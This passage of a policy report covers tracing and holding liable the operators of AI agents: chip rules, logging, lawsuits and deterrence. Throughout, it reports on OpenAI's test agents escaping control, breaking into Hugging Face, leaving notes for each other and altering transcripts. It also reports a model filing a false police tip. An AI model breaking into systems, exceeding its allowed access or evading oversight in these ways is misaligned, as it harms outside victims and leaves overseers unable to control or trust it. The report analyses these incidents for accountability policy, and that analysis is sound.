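An operator could use this to prove that an agent ran inside a program that records every tool call and sends the record elsewhere. A bank or hospital could require such proof before giving an agent access to sensitive systems. If the agent later caused harm, investigators would have more reason to trust its log than the transcripts that OpenAI's agents altered.

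But an attestation only identifies the program. An approved agent told to steal records would produce the same hash as one told to collect waiting times, unless the hash also covered the instructions. Thieves also wouldn't use attestation voluntarily, and the operator of a public website can hardly require it from every visitor.

In 2025, researchers also used an attack called TEE.fail to show that someone with physical access to a server could extract its keys and forge attestations. Operators have that access to hardware they own, but normally not to machines they rent.

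Confidential computing can also deprive investigators of evidence, because a provider that takes a snapshot of an encrypted machine's memory gets data it can't read. A careful criminal may therefore want the encryption without the attestation. A provider could remove that option by offering the two only together, with an approved logging program, but this would also deny private computing to customers whose software nobody had approved.

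### American rules on chips abroad

Commerce's November 2026 rule is unusual because it covers running models as well as training them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists cyber-espionage and disruption among the dangers. The rule's licence requirement for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies applies to all computing except commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

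The requirement also covers data centres that take on such customers after buying their chips. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to keep serving them, or face export restrictions. A separate licence requirement applies to chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American-owned companies that meet reporting conditions are exempt from this separate requirement.

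The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but it seems not to have become law. The Act would let the Commerce Department control remote use of a chip in much the same way as a shipment. This matters because the November rule focuses on data centres overseas, while a foreign company can also rent chips inside the United States.

Three other bills were close to being added to the annual defence bill in early December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed on 3 December. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Nvidia's more powerful chips to China for at least 18 months and also targets Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres. Another, the MATCH Act, concerns chipmaking equipment and has no bearing on attribution.

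The third, the Chip Security Act, would make the Commerce Department require a way to check whether exported AI chips have been diverted. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements, and signals from the chips as possible methods. The semiconductor industry's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia privately told him it could meet them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the version a House committee passed in March would give Commerce a year to impose the requirement and allow "periodic" inspections. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand.

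Without waiting for the law, Nvidia said on 30 November that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software already covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location partly from how long messages take to travel (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). A reply that arrives over optical fibre within a millisecond of the request can't have come from more than about 100 kilometres away.

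Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That should be enough to show that a chip meant for Malaysia is in Beijing. It might not be enough to distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian data centres across the strait, and it can't identify a customer.

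| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it could tell an investigator | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| November remote-access rule | In force | Who owns the largest Chinese customers of overseas data centres | Small rentals and most other nationalities |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House only | Who applied for a licence to rent controlled chips | Ordinary processors, and any rentals Commerce left unlicensed |
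| AI Overwatch Act | Expected in the defence bill | Possibly which Chinese companies rent advanced chips abroad | Operators elsewhere |
| Chip Security Act | Expected in the defence bill | Whether an exported chip has been diverted | Who is using the chip |
| Nvidia's tracking requirement | Announced without a start date | Roughly where a neocloud's chips are | Who is using the chips |
| Cloud Security Act | Introduced in June | Misuse that a provider chose to report | Misuse that nobody noticed |

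The Cloud Security Act may be the most useful of these bills for tracing agents, though it has attracted less attention than the chip bills. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), it would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to Commerce. A provider that spotted a group of linked accounts could then report them with less legal risk. But Commerce is concerned with exports, and the hospital would benefit only if the department passed the reports on.

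Chip location adds little to an ordinary investigation, because the IP address in the victim's log already leads to the provider. It could help when there is no known provider, for instance if an operator runs an open-weight model on smuggled chips. But it would at best give investigators an area to search, and the operator would have good reason to stop the chips from reporting their location.

### Would a large fleet be easier to see?

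Critics can reasonably say that monitoring hardware is a poor way to find small operations. A thousand agents need only one good server, their tools run on ordinary machines, and the amount of computing doesn't indicate intent. Al Ramiah and colleagues also acknowledge that better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability, so any fixed threshold becomes less useful over time.

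Supporters of compute governance can fairly reply that very large fleets still need a lot of hardware controlled by a few companies. The November rule's threshold of 12 million units is equivalent to about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If each agent uses the same model as before and processes 50 tokens a second without a break, it needs 10¹³ operations a second. With the chips again working at a fifth of their theoretical speed, a data centre at the threshold could run about 15,000 agents at once. A million agents would need nearly 70 times as much hardware, which someone would have to supply, power and bill for.

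Compute governance works less well for agents than for training because agents can work separately and exchange short messages, as those that attacked Hugging Face did through a message board. Chips that train a model together must exchange data constantly over fast links, so spreading a training run across unrelated data centres is difficult. An operator could divide 15,000 agents among ten companies and lose little. Morrison Foerster explains that the November rule adds together data centres that are networked to share work, but ten competing companies would probably not count as linked.

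The data centre's customer may also not be the agents' operator. If the agents use a hosted model, the customer is the model vendor, whose chips serve many operators at once, so the compute provider would see only the vendor's normal business. That was probably also true of the attack on Hugging Face, where the 700 or so agents would have been a small part of OpenAI's computing. Only the vendor can separate one operator's agents from the rest, and it does so through accounts rather than chips.

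The reply is strongest for someone running tens of thousands of agents on an open-weight model. No vendor has a log, and few people own enough chips to run that many agents, so a compute provider may hold the only outside record of who was responsible. Regulators could lower the threshold to cover smaller fleets, but a threshold low enough to catch the thousand agents would also cover anyone who rents a single eight-chip server for two weeks. Many ordinary businesses rent that much to run a chatbot, and the hospital's forty machines would still fall below the threshold.

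## Who is legally liable for what the agents did?

To hold a person or company liable for an operation, someone must both trace it to them and show that they broke a particular legal rule. Most of the relevant rules predate AI agents. They work well against a thief who uses an agent as a tool, but they are harder to apply when an agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to enter, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

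Four parties might be liable: the operator, the model developer, the compute provider and the owner of any intermediate host. The developer, the company that trained the model, is often also the vendor, and in the Hugging Face case the developer, OpenAI, was also the operator. A prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and for hacking offences that usually includes proving what the accused intended. In a civil case, the victim normally has to show only that their claim is more likely true than not, and proving carelessness is often enough.

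### Crimes that require intent

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Its broadest provision makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Another provision covers people who intentionally damage a computer by knowingly sending a program or command. Two others cover reckless or accidental damage, but only by people who intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation.

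These provisions easily cover a thief who sends an agent to steal patient records, even if the agent chose every step, because federal law treats a person who wilfully causes a criminal act as if they had committed it themselves. They fit the company with the waiting-times website less easily. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court thought that collecting data from pages open to everyone probably does not breach the Act. On that view, the company's agent would have breached the Act only when it tried to get past a login, which the company had not asked it to do.

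An older case, *United States v. Morris* (1991), resembles one involving a runaway agent. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. He meant it to spread quietly, but it spread much faster than he expected and crashed machines at universities and military sites. Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he intended the damage as well as the unauthorized access. A federal appeals court disagreed and upheld his conviction. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

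The precedent only partly helps prosecutors. Morris did not intend the damage, but he had written his program to break into other people's computers by guessing passwords and exploiting flaws. By OpenAI's account, its staff wanted agents to exploit flaws only inside a test environment. Prosecutors would therefore have trouble proving that the staff intended to break into anyone else's computers. In 1986, Congress also changed the required state of mind for access from "knowingly" to "intentionally" to exclude people who get in by mistake or through carelessness.

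A prosecutor could reply that the June alert had warned OpenAI before it restarted the tests. American courts sometimes treat wilful blindness as knowledge. But in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that defendants are wilfully blind only if they believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, which looks more like poor judgement than wilful blindness.

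The agents' own reasoning would not establish the state of mind needed to convict a company of a crime. *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that a civil complaint against OpenAI cites agents that recognised their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". But a court would look for a person's state of mind, because a company normally commits a crime through its employees and an AI agent is not an employee. No prosecutor seems to have charged anyone over the breach. Florida has a criminal investigation of OpenAI, discussed in an article on harm from chatbots (Rinkerman, 2026), but it began before July.

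British law leads to much the same result. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits the basic offence only if they intend to gain access and know that the access is unauthorised. A more serious offence covers people who are reckless about impairing a computer, but they too must know that their act is unauthorised. An EU directive of 2013 requires member states to criminalise intentional access that breaches a security measure. It also makes a company liable if poor supervision by a senior person allowed someone under the company's authority to commit the offence for its benefit. This rule comes closer to describing a badly supervised agent, but it still requires a person to have committed the offence intentionally.

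### Suing the operator

The American hacking law also lets victims sue, and they must usually have lost at least $5,000 within a year. But they must prove the same intent a prosecutor would, and the law rules out claims for negligently designed software. A victim of an accident will normally do better with an ordinary negligence claim.

The hospital would then have to prove that the operator owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. Carelessness might be easy to prove if the waiting-times company let its agent try any method on any website and nobody read the agent's log. The kind of harm is a bigger problem, because American and English courts often refuse damages for financial loss when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. The hospital might therefore have to pay its own investigators even if the company admitted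 carelessness. Its claim would be stronger if the agent had corrupted patient records or stopped a scanner from working.

An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer took every precaution. That rule would not cover an AI agent, because an "agent" in law is a person who acts for another. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the case law, treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. The hospital would therefore have to prove that the company itself was at fault, whereas proving the employee's fault would have been enough if an employee had tried the passwords.

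If the law treats an agent as a tool, its operator can't avoid liability by blaming it. A chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024, the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

California wrote a similar principle into law with AB 316. Since January 2026, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI cannot argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Other defences remain available, such as arguing that the defendant could not have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it or that someone else shares the blame. The victim still has to prove every part of the claim.

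A lawsuit against OpenAI will test how much this helps. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued on 29 September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The suit relies on California's computer crime law, which applies to anyone who "knowingly" accesses a computer without permission or causes such access. AB 316 stops OpenAI from blaming the agents, but LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. OpenAI's alerts in May and June are good evidence that it could have foreseen an escape, but weaker evidence that it knew its agents would enter, or were entering, Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

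LASST does not own the computers that the agents entered, so it is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. As its loss, LASST cites the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public on the attack. The California Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that diverted staff time can meet this requirement. LASST is seeking a court order forbidding unauthorised access by OpenAI's agents, not damages. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, says it sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was not acting, for what he called "structural reasons". OpenAI is one of Hugging Face's customers, which may be part of the reason.

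### Suing the model developer

If the operator only rented access to a model, the victim might sue the company that made it. American product liability law can make the maker of a defective product pay without proof of carelessness, but courts haven't settled whether an AI model is a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let such claims proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over a boy's suicide. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes a similar California suit involving ChatGPT and a 23-year-old user. A California court has since grouped suits against OpenAI to proceed together (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Courts may use these cases to decide whether a chatbot is a product, but a hospital with only financial losses would still face the same obstacle as in a negligence claim.

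Another reason product liability fits the Hugging Face attack badly is that it applies to products a company supplies to others, and nearly all the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model. OpenAI was running that model in an internal test, so a claim over the attack would have to treat OpenAI mainly as the operator. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* wrongly describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model in July.

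When someone deliberately misuses a model, the developer can argue that the user's crime caused the harm. Brown (2026), in *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*, reports a suit by the family of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University. The family claims that ChatGPT helped the suspect plan the shooting. How courts treat such claims will also affect hacking cases. A developer that had been warned about an account would have a much weaker defense than one with no reason to suspect it.

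Europe is about to change its rules. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The victim still has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but the directive makes this easier in three ways:

- Once a victim has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence.
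- If the maker does not disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective, unless the maker proves otherwise.
- If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided the victim shows that they are likely.

The hospital could not claim under the directive, because only individuals can. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of data not used professionally. If a commercial scheduling agent disabled the hospital's booking system and a patient was harmed by a delayed operation, the patient could sue the agent's maker under the directive, but the hospital would have to rely on national law for its own losses. The directive also exempts free open-source software supplied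 outside a business, so it may not cover some of the models that criminals download.

A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have suited the hospital better. The European Commission proposed it in 2022, and it covered claims by companies as well as individuals. Courts could have ordered defendants to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and presumed that a defendant who refused had breached the relevant duty of care. In some cases, they could also have presumed that the breach had led to what the AI did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so businesses still have to rely on the separate fault rules of the 27 member states.

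### Suing whoever supplied the machine

A compute provider is easy to find and usually able to pay, but hard to sue successfully. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by providing services the terrorists' organisation used. The plaintiffs needed to show that the companies consciously took part in the wrongdoing. A provider whose system automatically rented out forty machines for ten minutes would have an even stronger defence. That defence could weaken if the hospital reported the account and the provider then let it rent another forty.

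American providers also have immunity under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a fraudster uses a rented machine to host a fake billing website, the provider is probably immune even after someone complains. It is less clear that the immunity covers a break-in. The hospital could argue that it is suing the provider for renting machines to a known attacker, not for publishing anything. A model vendor has a weaker claim to immunity than a compute provider because its own model writes the text.

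The EU's Digital Services Act protects hosting companies, and its recitals list cloud computing as an example of hosting. A provider is not liable for what a customer stores if it does not know of illegal activity, or if it acts quickly once it finds out. The Act also forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor customers. A report from the hospital matters more in Europe because a provider that ignores a clear and specific warning can lose its protection. Losing it does not by itself make the provider liable, and the hospital would still need a ground for suing under national law.

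The owner of an intermediate host is normally another victim, and courts are reluctant to make one person pay for a stranger's crime. Modal's customer was unusually exposed, because its application would run anyone's code. But Hugging Face would also have to prove that closing the application would have prevented the harm. The agents were resourceful and had stolen logins to several services, so they might well have found another machine.

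| Party | To convict, prove | To win damages, prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Intentional, unauthorised access | Carelessness that caused a recognised kind of harm | Nobody intended the access, or the loss is purely financial |
| Model developer | That it knowingly helped | Carelessness or a defective product | Someone else's crime came in between |
| Compute provider | That it knowingly helped | Carelessness, usually after a warning, and no immunity | It did not know what the machines were doing |
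| Owner of an intermediate host | That it knowingly helped | Careless security without which the harm would not have happened | The intruder could have used another machine |

### California against OpenAI

Government lawyers have taken a different approach, because they can act for the public without showing that anyone suffered a compensable loss. On 3 August 2026, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen other state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking the company to preserve eleven categories of records, including everything about the attack, earlier intrusions and the notes agents had left for each other. They warned that a court could penalise OpenAI if it lost any of these records. They also asked it to stop tests that prompt models to carry out advanced attacks until it had shown it could run them safely.

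The letter, which is not a lawsuit, says that OpenAI "may have violated" consumer-protection and privacy laws. Of the fifteen states, only Florida seems to have sued. Its case began in June, before the attack, and concerns ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability and public nuisance among the lawsuit's ten counts. On 28 September, Florida asked the court for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight.

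California was not among the fifteen. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contains two main claims. The first, under the Unfair Competition Law, is that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models and ignored its own policies. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares.

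Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He rejects the idea that the agents simply went rogue. A prosecutor would have difficulty proving that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in, but neither claim requires that proof.

He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint contrasts this with the 27 incidents OpenAI had disclosed publicly. The gap could matter to the claim that OpenAI misled people. But the figures do not show that there were more than 80 attacks on outsiders. A loss of control could be anything from an agent reaching a forbidden server inside OpenAI to another incident like the one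 at Hugging Face. OpenAI may also have had reasons to consider some incidents too minor to publish.

The two sides also disagree about records. Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September, and he alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He says it provided publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The dispute matters for attribution because OpenAI holds nearly all the evidence about its agents. Even when an operator is identified and has complete logs, it can still be hard to hold accountable if it decides what to hand over.

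OpenAI disputes the case. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri, quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), said the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the reports and stronger safeguards that followed the attack and said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. OpenAI has acknowledged the attack, but the claims that it misled people, created a nuisance and obstructed the investigation remain allegations, and no court seems to have ruled on them.

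California is seeking orders to end the alleged practices and remove the nuisance, civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, restitution, and the surrender of any resulting profits. The penalties depend heavily on how the court counts violations. Eighty incidents would cost the two defendants $400,000 together, a small sum for OpenAI. If the court counted a million misled customers, the total would be $5 billion. None of the penalties would go to Hugging Face. Restitution probably would not help Hugging Face either. Under this law, restitution generally returns money that the defendant took, and OpenAI did not receive the money Hugging Face spent on cleanup.

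The nuisance claim could have the largest practical effect, but its prospects are uncertain. California courts have applied public nuisance law to makers of lead paint, who settled in 2019 for $305 million. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson and warned against extending nuisance law to products. OpenAI can also argue that an attack on one company did not interfere with a right of the whole community. Bonta responds that any service connected to the internet could be attacked next.

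Another group of organisations has asked for broader orders. In November, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) named Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. It cites incidents at several companies, including a false tip to Philadelphia police from an Anthropic model. The same court may therefore have to decide whether one company was unusually careless or the whole industry's testing is unlawful. OpenAI's remark about being singled out would help it more on the first question than on the second.

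### If the operator is missing or cannot pay

All these lawsuits are against companies that the plaintiffs can find and that have money, but the hospital may be unable to find the operator or collect anything from it. In California it could sue the operator as "Doe", a placeholder for an unknown defendant, but it would normally have only three years to find and serve the operator. Lawmakers and academics have proposed several changes that would make such a case easier to win, though some would help more than others when the operator has disappeared or is broke.

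Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed it for operators of high-risk AI, with limits of €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for other losses. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argued in a 2024 paper that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. The current American rule for such activities mainly covers physical harm, so a court would have to extend it to cover most computer break-ins.

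Compulsory insurance would cover damages that an operator cannot pay. The Parliament's proposal included it, and most countries already require drivers to have it. The Irreplaceable Education Fund cites a warning in Anthropic's November securities filing that the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers could easily afford to cover an ordinary break-in, but they would have to be willing to do so. A thief would not buy a policy, and California law forbids insurers from covering an insured person's wilful acts.

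The third proposal is to require operators to log what their technology does. An expert group advising the European Commission recommended this in 2019. If an operator failed to keep the log or refused to give the victim access to it, the court would presume whatever the log could have proved, and the operator would have to disprove it. Under current American federal rules, by contrast, a court can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic data was unfavourable to a party only if that party had a duty to keep it and destroyed it deliberately. That duty usually begins when a party can expect a lawsuit, so an operator can let a sandbox delete itself on schedule, before anyone has complained, without breaking these rules.

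Suppose the hospital lost $200,000. It has a 20 per cent chance of identifying the operator and, if it does, a 50 per cent chance of winning. The operator has $50,000. On average, the hospital would recover 0.2 × 0.5 × $50,000 = $5,000. These numbers are invented, as are those in the table, which changes one assumption at a time to show how much each proposal would help.

| Change | New assumption | Average recovery | If the operator cannot be found | If the operator cannot pay |
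|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $5,000 | Nothing | Only what the operator has |
| Reversed burden of proof | 80% chance of winning | $8,000 | Nothing | Only what the operator has |
| Strict liability | 90% chance of winning | $9,000 | Nothing | Only what the operator has |
| Compulsory insurance | $200,000 available | $20,000 | Nothing | Full payment, if insured |
| Strict liability and insurance | Both of the above | $36,000 | Nothing | Full payment, if insured |

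Insurance raises the hospital's average recovery more than either change to the rules of proof, because this operator has so little money. But even a hospital certain to win against a fully insured operator would recover only $40,000 on average, because four times out of five it could not identify anyone to sue. Raising the chance of identification from 20 to 40 per cent would double every figure in the table.

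Reversing the burden of proof helps less against someone who is hiding, because it applies only once the hospital has a defendant, and by then the hardest part of the investigation is over. It is most useful against an identified company that lacks records or won't produce them. It could be unfair to a small company that used a sandbox's default settings and now has to prove what its agent did not do. Limiting the presumption to facts that a required log would have contained would reduce this risk. A company could then lose the argument about how many passwords its agent tried without having to disprove that it caused the hospital's other problems that day.

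If the operator can't be found, the law could make someone else strictly liable. A model developer is usually easier to find than the operator and better able to pay, and the hospital would only have to show which model the agent used. But the hospital may not know this, just as Dream did not know which model was used in the attack on Taiwan's government. If the model was open-weight, its developer could not have monitored the operator or ended their access. Strict liability would be easier to apply to compute providers, because the hospital can trace the addresses in its log to the provider. But it would conflict with the EU's hosting rules and raise prices for honest customers to cover the harm done by dishonest ones.

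He and colleagues argue that a victim has a legal remedy only if the action can be traced to a definite legal person, since someone could watch an anonymous agent in perfect detail and still have nobody to sue. That is true of lawsuits, but victims can also be compensated without one. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund, compensates victims of uninsured and unidentified drivers. The EU's new product liability directive allows member states to set up funds for injured people when nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent.

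A small charge on cloud computing could finance a similar fund for agent operations. If the fund paid 1,000 claims of $200,000 a year, it would cost $200 million, or 0.05 per cent of the roughly $400 billion the world spent on cloud infrastructure in 2025. The fund would have to check that an agent caused the loss, which is often uncertain, and might reasonably pay less to victims who had neglected basic security. Paying the hospital would not hold the operator accountable, but the fund could take over the hospital's claim against the operator. Because the fund would receive claims from many victims, it might also notice that the same operator had harmed several of them.

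## Do identification and logging rules deter anyone?

Supporters of customer checks and logging rules hope to prevent some harm before lawsuits and compensation are needed, because operators who expect investigators to find them may take more care or not attack at all. No published study seems to have tested this for cloud customers or agents. The nearest evidence comes from similar rules for domain names, banks and phone cards, and from action against criminal online services.

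### When the risk outweighs the gain

A simple model treats deterrence as a calculation. A rational operator holds back when:

chance of identification and punishment × loss if punished > expected gain

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thief expects to make $50,000 from the hospital's patient records and would lose $500,000 in fines, legal costs and earnings if convicted. The thief would break even at a 10 per cent chance of conviction (50,000 ÷ 500,000). If a new rule raises the chance from 1 to 3 per cent, the thief's expected loss rises from $5,000 to $15,000. This is still far below the $50,000 gain, so the rule does not deter this thief.

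The rule deters only people who expect to gain between $5,000 and $15,000. Anyone expecting less already had reason to hold back, and anyone expecting more will still go ahead.

Agents make the problem worse because they let one operator repeat an operation cheaply. If each operation carries a 3 per cent risk of conviction, thirty operations carry a 60 per cent chance of at least one conviction. But thirty operations would bring in $1.5 million, while the expected loss would be about $300,000 if the thief loses the $500,000 only once.

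### Certainty, speed and severity

People seem to respond more to the chance of punishment than to its severity, although doubling either has the same effect in the formula. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarises a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, calls the certainty of being caught a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment. Nagin later narrowed this in *Deterrence* to the certainty of apprehension, as opposed to the severity of what follows. A review from the research company NSI (2024) ranks likelihood first, speed second and severity last, and reports that studies typically find a significant effect when they measure how certain people think punishment is.

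Most of this research concerns ordinary crime, so it may not apply fully to hackers in other countries. If it does, customer checks would have difficulty deterring them, because an arrest takes much more than a name on an account. A ten-month wait for records from abroad would weaken deterrence even when the case ends in a conviction. Operators also can't be deterred by risks they don't know about. For example, a control-plane log that Google keeps for 400 days may help convict an operator, but it won't deter one who has never heard of it.

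### Spammers moved from China to Russia

Domain names are a close parallel to short-lived machines, because criminals buy them online in bulk and discard them after use. In 2007 and 2008, a .cn domain often cost one yuan, or 10 to 15 US cents, and the buyer needed few documents. On 14 December 2009, China's registry began requiring and validating paper documents.

*On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, 2011) compared spam and registration records from before and after the change. Spammers stopped registering .cn addresses almost at once. By mid-January they were registering about as many addresses ending in Russia's .ru as they previously had in .cn. Their stockpile of .cn addresses lasted another six weeks. The total volume of spam did not change.

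The study can't separate the effect of the paperwork from that of the price, which rose to about $10 at the same time. Russia tightened its rules too, but the company M86 Security found little effect on spam registrations there, according to Network Computing. One Russian registrar had accepted 4,000 such registrations in a month.

A rule on cloud customers in one country would probably push some criminals abroad in the same way. Others could open accounts before the rule took effect, or buy old ones. Providers can also move: after India issued its 2022 directions, several large VPN companies removed their servers from the country, so customers who wanted no records could still use those companies through servers elsewhere.

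More recent evidence is a little more encouraging. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) compared the registrars and domain endings that criminals chose for about 28,000 phishing domains. Stringent restrictions were associated with 63 per cent fewer malicious domains, though these restrictions include more than identity checks. Each dollar off the price was associated with 49 per cent more. Registrars that let customers register domains or open accounts by program had 401 per cent more, which is worrying for cloud computing, where customers order nearly everything that way.

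These are correlations, and a criminal who avoids a strict registrar may use a lax one instead. If every registrar were strict, the total might fall by much more or much less than 63 per cent. Nosyk and colleagues also found that the speed at which registrars took down malicious domains made little difference, probably because phishers can steal enough passwords in a short time. Fast takedowns may also make little difference against an agent that needs a machine for only ten minutes.

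### Banks detect more laundering, but crime continues

Anti-money-laundering rules are the model for customer checks in the cloud. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets the standards and evaluates each country about once a decade on a schedule fixed in advance. *No Country for Dirty Money* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) uses this schedule to compare countries under evaluation with similar countries that are not.

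Detected cases of money laundering rose by 31 per cent (37 per cent in another summary by Fracassi and colleagues). The rules had no measurable effect on fraud, drug trafficking or human trafficking in the next four years. Fracassi and colleagues warn against concluding that the rules don't work, because crime data are unreliable, four years may be too short, and better detection adds cases to the statistics even if crime is falling. They also cite estimates that authorities intercept only 0.1 to 1.1 per cent of illicit money.

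When rules tighten in one place, some of the money moves elsewhere. Several Caribbean financial centres tightened their rules in 2009, and RFBerlin's *When Offshore Money Comes Home* reports that the American counties with the closest links to them then lost about 3 per cent of their offshore connections. Those counties also gained about 0.6 per cent more local businesses, equivalent to some 47,000 nationwide. The new firms had few workers and unusually high revenue per worker, as front companies often do. This evidence is indirect, since nobody showed that any particular firm was laundering money.

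In a review, the criminologists Peter Reuter and Mirko Nazzari found no evidence that money laundering has declined since the anti-money-laundering system began in 1989, according to Maryland Today's *Banks' Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist*. They did find that banks' alerts had helped the police catch drug dealers. Identification and logging rules for cloud computing would probably also be better at detecting crime than at reducing it. They may do worse than the banking rules, because banks monitor payments as well as checking names, and because an attacker who can't rent a machine can hijack one.

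### What anonymity costs

Many governments require people to show identification when they buy a SIM card. The GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, whose members have to pay for these checks, says in *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs* that there is no empirical evidence that they directly reduce crime. Privacy International, a campaign group, says in its *101* guide that Mexico repealed its law after three years without any improvement in preventing or investigating the crimes concerned, and that Pakistan's law led to a black market and more identity fraud.

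Some officials, however, say registration reduces crime. Mozambique's regulator mainly credits a new registration process for a 64 per cent fall in telecom fraud in 2025, according to Telecompaper's *Mozambican telecom fraud drops 64% in 2025*. Philippine police recorded a 42.9 per cent drop in cybercrime after registration became fully mandatory, according to Manila Bulletin's *SIM card registration works*. Both figures come from bodies with a stake in the policy, and neither seems to rest on a comparison with places without the rule. Enforcement also varies. Indonesia had reached 9.3 million biometric registrations by July 2026, according to Khalisha's (2026) *Biometric SIM registration hit 9.3 million as govt cracks down on misuse*, but the government had caught some retailers bypassing the procedure.

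Black-market prices may be better evidence than crime figures. Many websites text a code to new users to check that they have a phone number, and vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell access to these codes. The second column of the table gives average prices for the year to July 2025, from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The other columns show multiples of these prices.

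| Country | One account | Forty accounts | 10,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $197 | $49,300 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $130 | $32,400 |
| United States | $0.26 | $10 | $2,600 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $4 | $1,000 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $3 | $800 |

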